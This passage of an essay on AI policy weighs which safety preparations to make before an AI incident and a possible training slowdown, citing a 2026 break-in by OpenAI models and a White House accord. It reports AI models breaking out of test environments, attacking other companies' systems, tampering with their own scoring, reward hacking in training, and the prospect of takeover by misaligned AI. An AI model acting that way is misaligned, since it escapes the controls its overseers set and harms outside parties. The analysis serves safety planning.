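The heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, about 11 weeks after the Hugging Face break-in ended on July 13. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports. They were already doing some of this or had promised to.

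Suppose a project such as a tested standard for those outside audits needed 26 weeks. People would have had to start at the end of March, about 15 weeks before the incident, to finish it in time for the accord. Most outsiders had even less time, because OpenAI did not disclose its models' role until July 21.

Some work fit into the window. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, and the outside investigators published their report on the agents' behavior after five weeks. But METR's team did not begin work inside Anthropic until mid-October, two weeks after the accord.

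The rules can still change after the accord. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the voluntary steps into law, and a new Congress meets in January 2027. A 26-week project that began on the day the break-in ended would be ready that month. So 11 weeks is only the length of the first response, and nobody can know in advance how long a window for changing the rules will last.

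Nobody knows when the next incident will come. Suppose serious incidents happen at random, once a year on average, and each opens an 11-week window. A 26-week project that starts today has a 75% chance of being ready before the next window closes. The chance is 45% for a one-year project and 17% for a two-year project. A project that misses that window may still be ready for a later incident.

Faster AI progress would make the same window less useful. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half once AI does all AI research, if no other bottleneck appeared. AI would then make about two years of progress, at today's pace, in 11 weeks. They conclude that governments have to prepare in advance because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set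 up.

### Comparing five kinds of work

The table applies the four tests to the main kinds of preparation.

| Work | Slower than 11 weeks? | Depends on the incident? | Useful without a slowdown? | Would others do it once alarmed? | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis tools | Reliable tools are; a first investigation isn't | The findings do, the tools mostly don't | Yes | Companies would, for their own models | Tools now, findings afterward |
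| Verification | Hardware is; sealing idle clusters may not be | Very little | Partly, for example to enforce export controls | Some would, but alarm can't make chip design quick | Hardware now |
| Ready-made proposals | Finding sponsors often is | Partly | Some are, such as outside testing | Yes, but in a hurry | General modules now, final details afterward |
| Reporting channels | A legal duty usually is | No | Yes | Perhaps, but too late for the first incident | Now |
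| Alignment research | Most of it is | Some does | Yes | Companies would expand it | Now, with some staff free to change course |

Reporting channels do best on these tests. They are useful after any kind of incident, and without them the public may never learn that one has happened. Similarly, Chan and colleagues recommend regular reporting on automated AI research because much of the automation happens inside companies, where governments can't see it.

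The last test is the easiest to misjudge, because alarm brings people and money but can't make up for lost time. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic quickly improved their own monitoring and test environments. A charity that had spent the previous year designing better test environments for them might have added little. But no amount of alarm in July could have produced a chip by September that both the United States and China trusted.

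Alarmed people may also do the work badly. The Kill Switch Act, for example, has a gap in its coverage of testing. A better test of whether to prepare a proposal in advance is therefore whether others would do the work well enough in the time available.

Some jobs have to wait for the incident, such as establishing its cause, deciding which models share the fault, and choosing how long a particular training ban should last. Preparing for them mostly means having skilled people who can drop their other work, and agreements that give those people access.

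### Would researchers have anything to study?

A pause helps alignment research only if researchers can use the time. Amodei thinks they could not have used a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or cheating. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the problems researchers want to understand, so he thinks an extra year or two would now help greatly.

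The research of 2025 and 2026 supports him on this point. For example, researchers could not have studied how cheating in training leads to sabotage with models too weak to attempt sabotage. But the same argument could count against pausing now, if the models that eventually become dangerous are very different from today's.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the people behind the AI 2040 scenario, considers a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers would have had to throw away most of what they learned. The author therefore cares more about how much relevant safety work gets done during a slowdown than about how long it lasts. A well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the risk more than a ten-year pause that began when models were too weak for much relevant work.

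People who want to pause sooner reply that waiting has the same problem. One of them argues, in a response to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, that developers who keep building stronger models learn only that they have survived so far, not that it is safe to continue. This goes too far, since the incidents of 2026 taught researchers a lot and did little direct harm. But a company can't rely on the next incident being as mild.

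### When to pause

Another reason to pause later is that AI can do some of the research. Chan and colleagues cite work from April 2026 in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. Suppose AI makes safety researchers 1.5 times as productive today and will make them 5 times as productive in a year. In a six-month pause, they would do what would take 9 months without AI if the company paused now, or 30 months if it waited a year. These figures are invented, but the real difference could be large.

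*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan based on this reasoning. The plan is for a company that leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and is willing to use most of that lead on safety. By default, the company pauses when its models are capable enough to take over AI safety research, then works on making them trustworthy enough to do that work. The roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a company follows the plan.

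The plan allows for an earlier pause if the company might lose control of its models before they reach that level. A warning shot could be evidence of that risk. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI could not reliably contain models that were still well short of replacing its researchers. After an incident like that, the company has to weigh the extra productivity from waiting against a risk that looks larger.

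### What weeks can achieve, and what takes years

A few weeks are enough to find and fix many known kinds of fault. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. In April it paused all changes to them for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as reward hacking and impossible tasks, and reinstated those only after they were fixed. The review did not prevent the summer's incidents, and Anthropic later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings.

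While OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold in August, the company gathered evidence by studying how models behaved in smaller runs. It also moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured computing environments before other research. A company can decide the order of such a move before an incident, with almost no effort.

Preparation also lets researchers run more ambitious experiments quickly. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, to see what its usual checks prevented. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Models from Anthropic's normal training misbehaved less. Anthropic published the results seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, probably helped by its existing records of which environments were faulty.

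Some research programs need several rounds of training. In a 2025 plan, Anthropic described auditing a model with many methods at once, roughly identifying the cause of any misalignment, then returning to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and trying again. It did something similar on a small scale in February 2026. When a model in training began writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer, Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. One round can fit into a short pause, but a series of rounds with careful audits could take months.

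Interpretability research is slower. In a 2025 essay, Amodei compared its goal to a very precise MRI scan of an AI model. Researchers had already worked toward that goal for several years, and he worried that AI was advancing faster than their research.

Other alignment problems may need far longer. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a 2025 post, raises the possibility that alignment requires 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. Hiring more people doesn't speed up such work much, although AI might shorten each step. *We're not ready* (2023) suggested, also tentatively, that even decades might not be enough.

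A slowdown might end before long research projects finish. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one AI 2040 writer estimates a 50% chance that an international deal would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the deal has an 87% chance of holding through a two-year project and about a 13% chance of holding through a 30-year one. Long research whose steps must be done in sequence therefore has to start before an incident and be able to continue after a slowdown ends.

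### If a halt bans all training

A strict halt could stop some of the most useful alignment research. *Executive summary*, an outline of the AI 2040 scenario, describes a plan that starts with a worldwide pause on new training runs and resumes training only after long negotiations. The table shows which work could continue during such a pause. The times are rough estimates, except for the month that Anthropic's review took and the range for serial research.

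| Research | Time needed | Could it continue without any training? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning an incident with one condition changed | Weeks | Yes, if the company has kept the model |
| Reviewing training environments | About a month | Yes, but nobody could test the repairs in training |
| Attacking monitoring systems to find gaps | Weeks | Yes |
| Training models with deliberate faults | Weeks to months | No, but researchers could study existing ones |
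| Auditing and retraining a model repeatedly | Months | Only the audits |
| Interpretability | Years | Mostly, on existing models |
| Serial theoretical research | Possibly 10 to 30 years | Yes |

Researchers could prepare for a ban by training a varied set of faulty models and storing them securely. Anthropic's investigation of its summer incidents relies partly on methods that need no new training, such as rerunning a model in a slightly changed environment and inspecting the model's internal state.

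Governments could also exempt safety research from a ban. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that this kind of detail matters more than whether there is a slowdown at all. It estimates the chance of a great future at 20% without a slowdown, 50% with ten years of strict computing limits and no exemption for safety research, and 95% with a well-managed slowdown of the same length. The well-managed version differs in other ways too, and these are the personal estimates of someone who helped design it. But if the exemption accounts for even a small part of the 45-point difference, its wording deserves careful work before an incident.

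But companies could use an exemption as a loophole, because a method that stops a model from cheating may also make it a better product. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, estimates that cutting research computing power to a tenth would make an explosive period of AI progress about six times slower. By that estimate, a company that misused an exemption for 10% of its computing power could keep advancing at about a sixth of its normal speed. A safer exemption would list the permitted experiments, limit their size and let outsiders inspect them.

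### The case against specializing

Preparing only for what follows an incident may achieve nothing, because there may be no incident, or no slowdown after one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of its suggested projects matter only if something has already slowed AI progress massively.

In the earlier worked example, 675 of the 3,000 dangerous worlds had a slowdown. To match general safety research overall, research that helps only during a slowdown must do about 4.4 times as much good in those worlds as general research does in an average dangerous world.

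Preventing danger could be worth more than preparing for a slowdown. In the same example, work that lowered the chance of danger from 30% to 29% would make 100 more of the 10,000 worlds safe. To do as much good, research for use during a slowdown would have to prevent a catastrophe in 15% of the 675 worlds where it could help. Anthropic suspects that its checks on training environments prevented worse incidents in 2026. If so, similar checks elsewhere would be valuable whether or not anyone agreed to slow down.

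Greenblatt advises focusing on plans that need little political will, and this also affects how long projects should be. His most ambitious plan assumes ten years for safety work, while his plan for a single leading company assumes two to nine months. A three-month project can be useful under both plans, but one that takes five years fits only the first.

Plans with many requirements are fragile too. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticizes Google's 2025 safety plan for depending on at least eight conditions, all of which must hold. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight hold only 43% of the time. Preparing for a slowdown has a similar weakness, since it helps only if an incident happens, governments respond with a slowdown, and somebody uses the prepared work.

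*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports a more fundamental objection from antra, a contributor at Anima Labs. Antra calls doing the science during a pause "a pipe dream", because secret AI development would be very profitable and politics would make it nearly impossible to end the pause. Antra doubts that rules on training could hold for more than three or four years and, even on optimistic assumptions, sees a 50% chance that rules passed after an incident would permanently damage alignment research.

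The post's author became more wary of pausing after this conversation, but replied that working out the rules in advance could avoid many of these problems. Pauses can also end, as in 2026, when OpenAI resumed training within weeks. But OpenAI made that decision alone, and many governments would find it harder to agree on when to restart. Even if antra is right about the three or four years, that is long enough for much of the research in the table, though not for decades of theory.

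### Preparing for both cases

Much of the most useful preparation is worth doing whether or not a slowdown happens. Incident reporting, better monitoring, checked training environments and interpretability all reduce risk while AI development continues, and all become more useful if it slows. Training more alignment researchers also helps in both cases. During a six-week pause, 300 researchers could do 1,800 person-weeks of work, while 900 could do 5,400. Without a pause, the extra 600 people would still be doing safety research.

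Specialized work makes the most sense before an incident when it takes little effort or when nobody could finish it in time afterward. A small team can draft a research exemption in a few months, so little is lost if governments never need it. Verification chips are expensive, but they take three to five years, so if work on them started only after an incident, they wouldn't be ready for the first years of a slowdown.

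For work between these extremes, funders can pay for the slow part first. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to prepare equipment that would let existing data centers serve customers but not train new models. A government could pay for a prototype and test it at one data center, then order large numbers only after an incident. This would remove much of the delay if a slowdown came, without committing most of the money beforehand.

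Funders could also decide before an incident how they would spend money after one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* asks people who doubt that AI could escape human control what would change their minds, and what they would then think of slowing down. A foundation could answer both questions now, write down which kinds of incident would release a reserve fund, and choose the teams that would receive it. If no such incident happened by a set date, the foundation could spend the money on general safety research.
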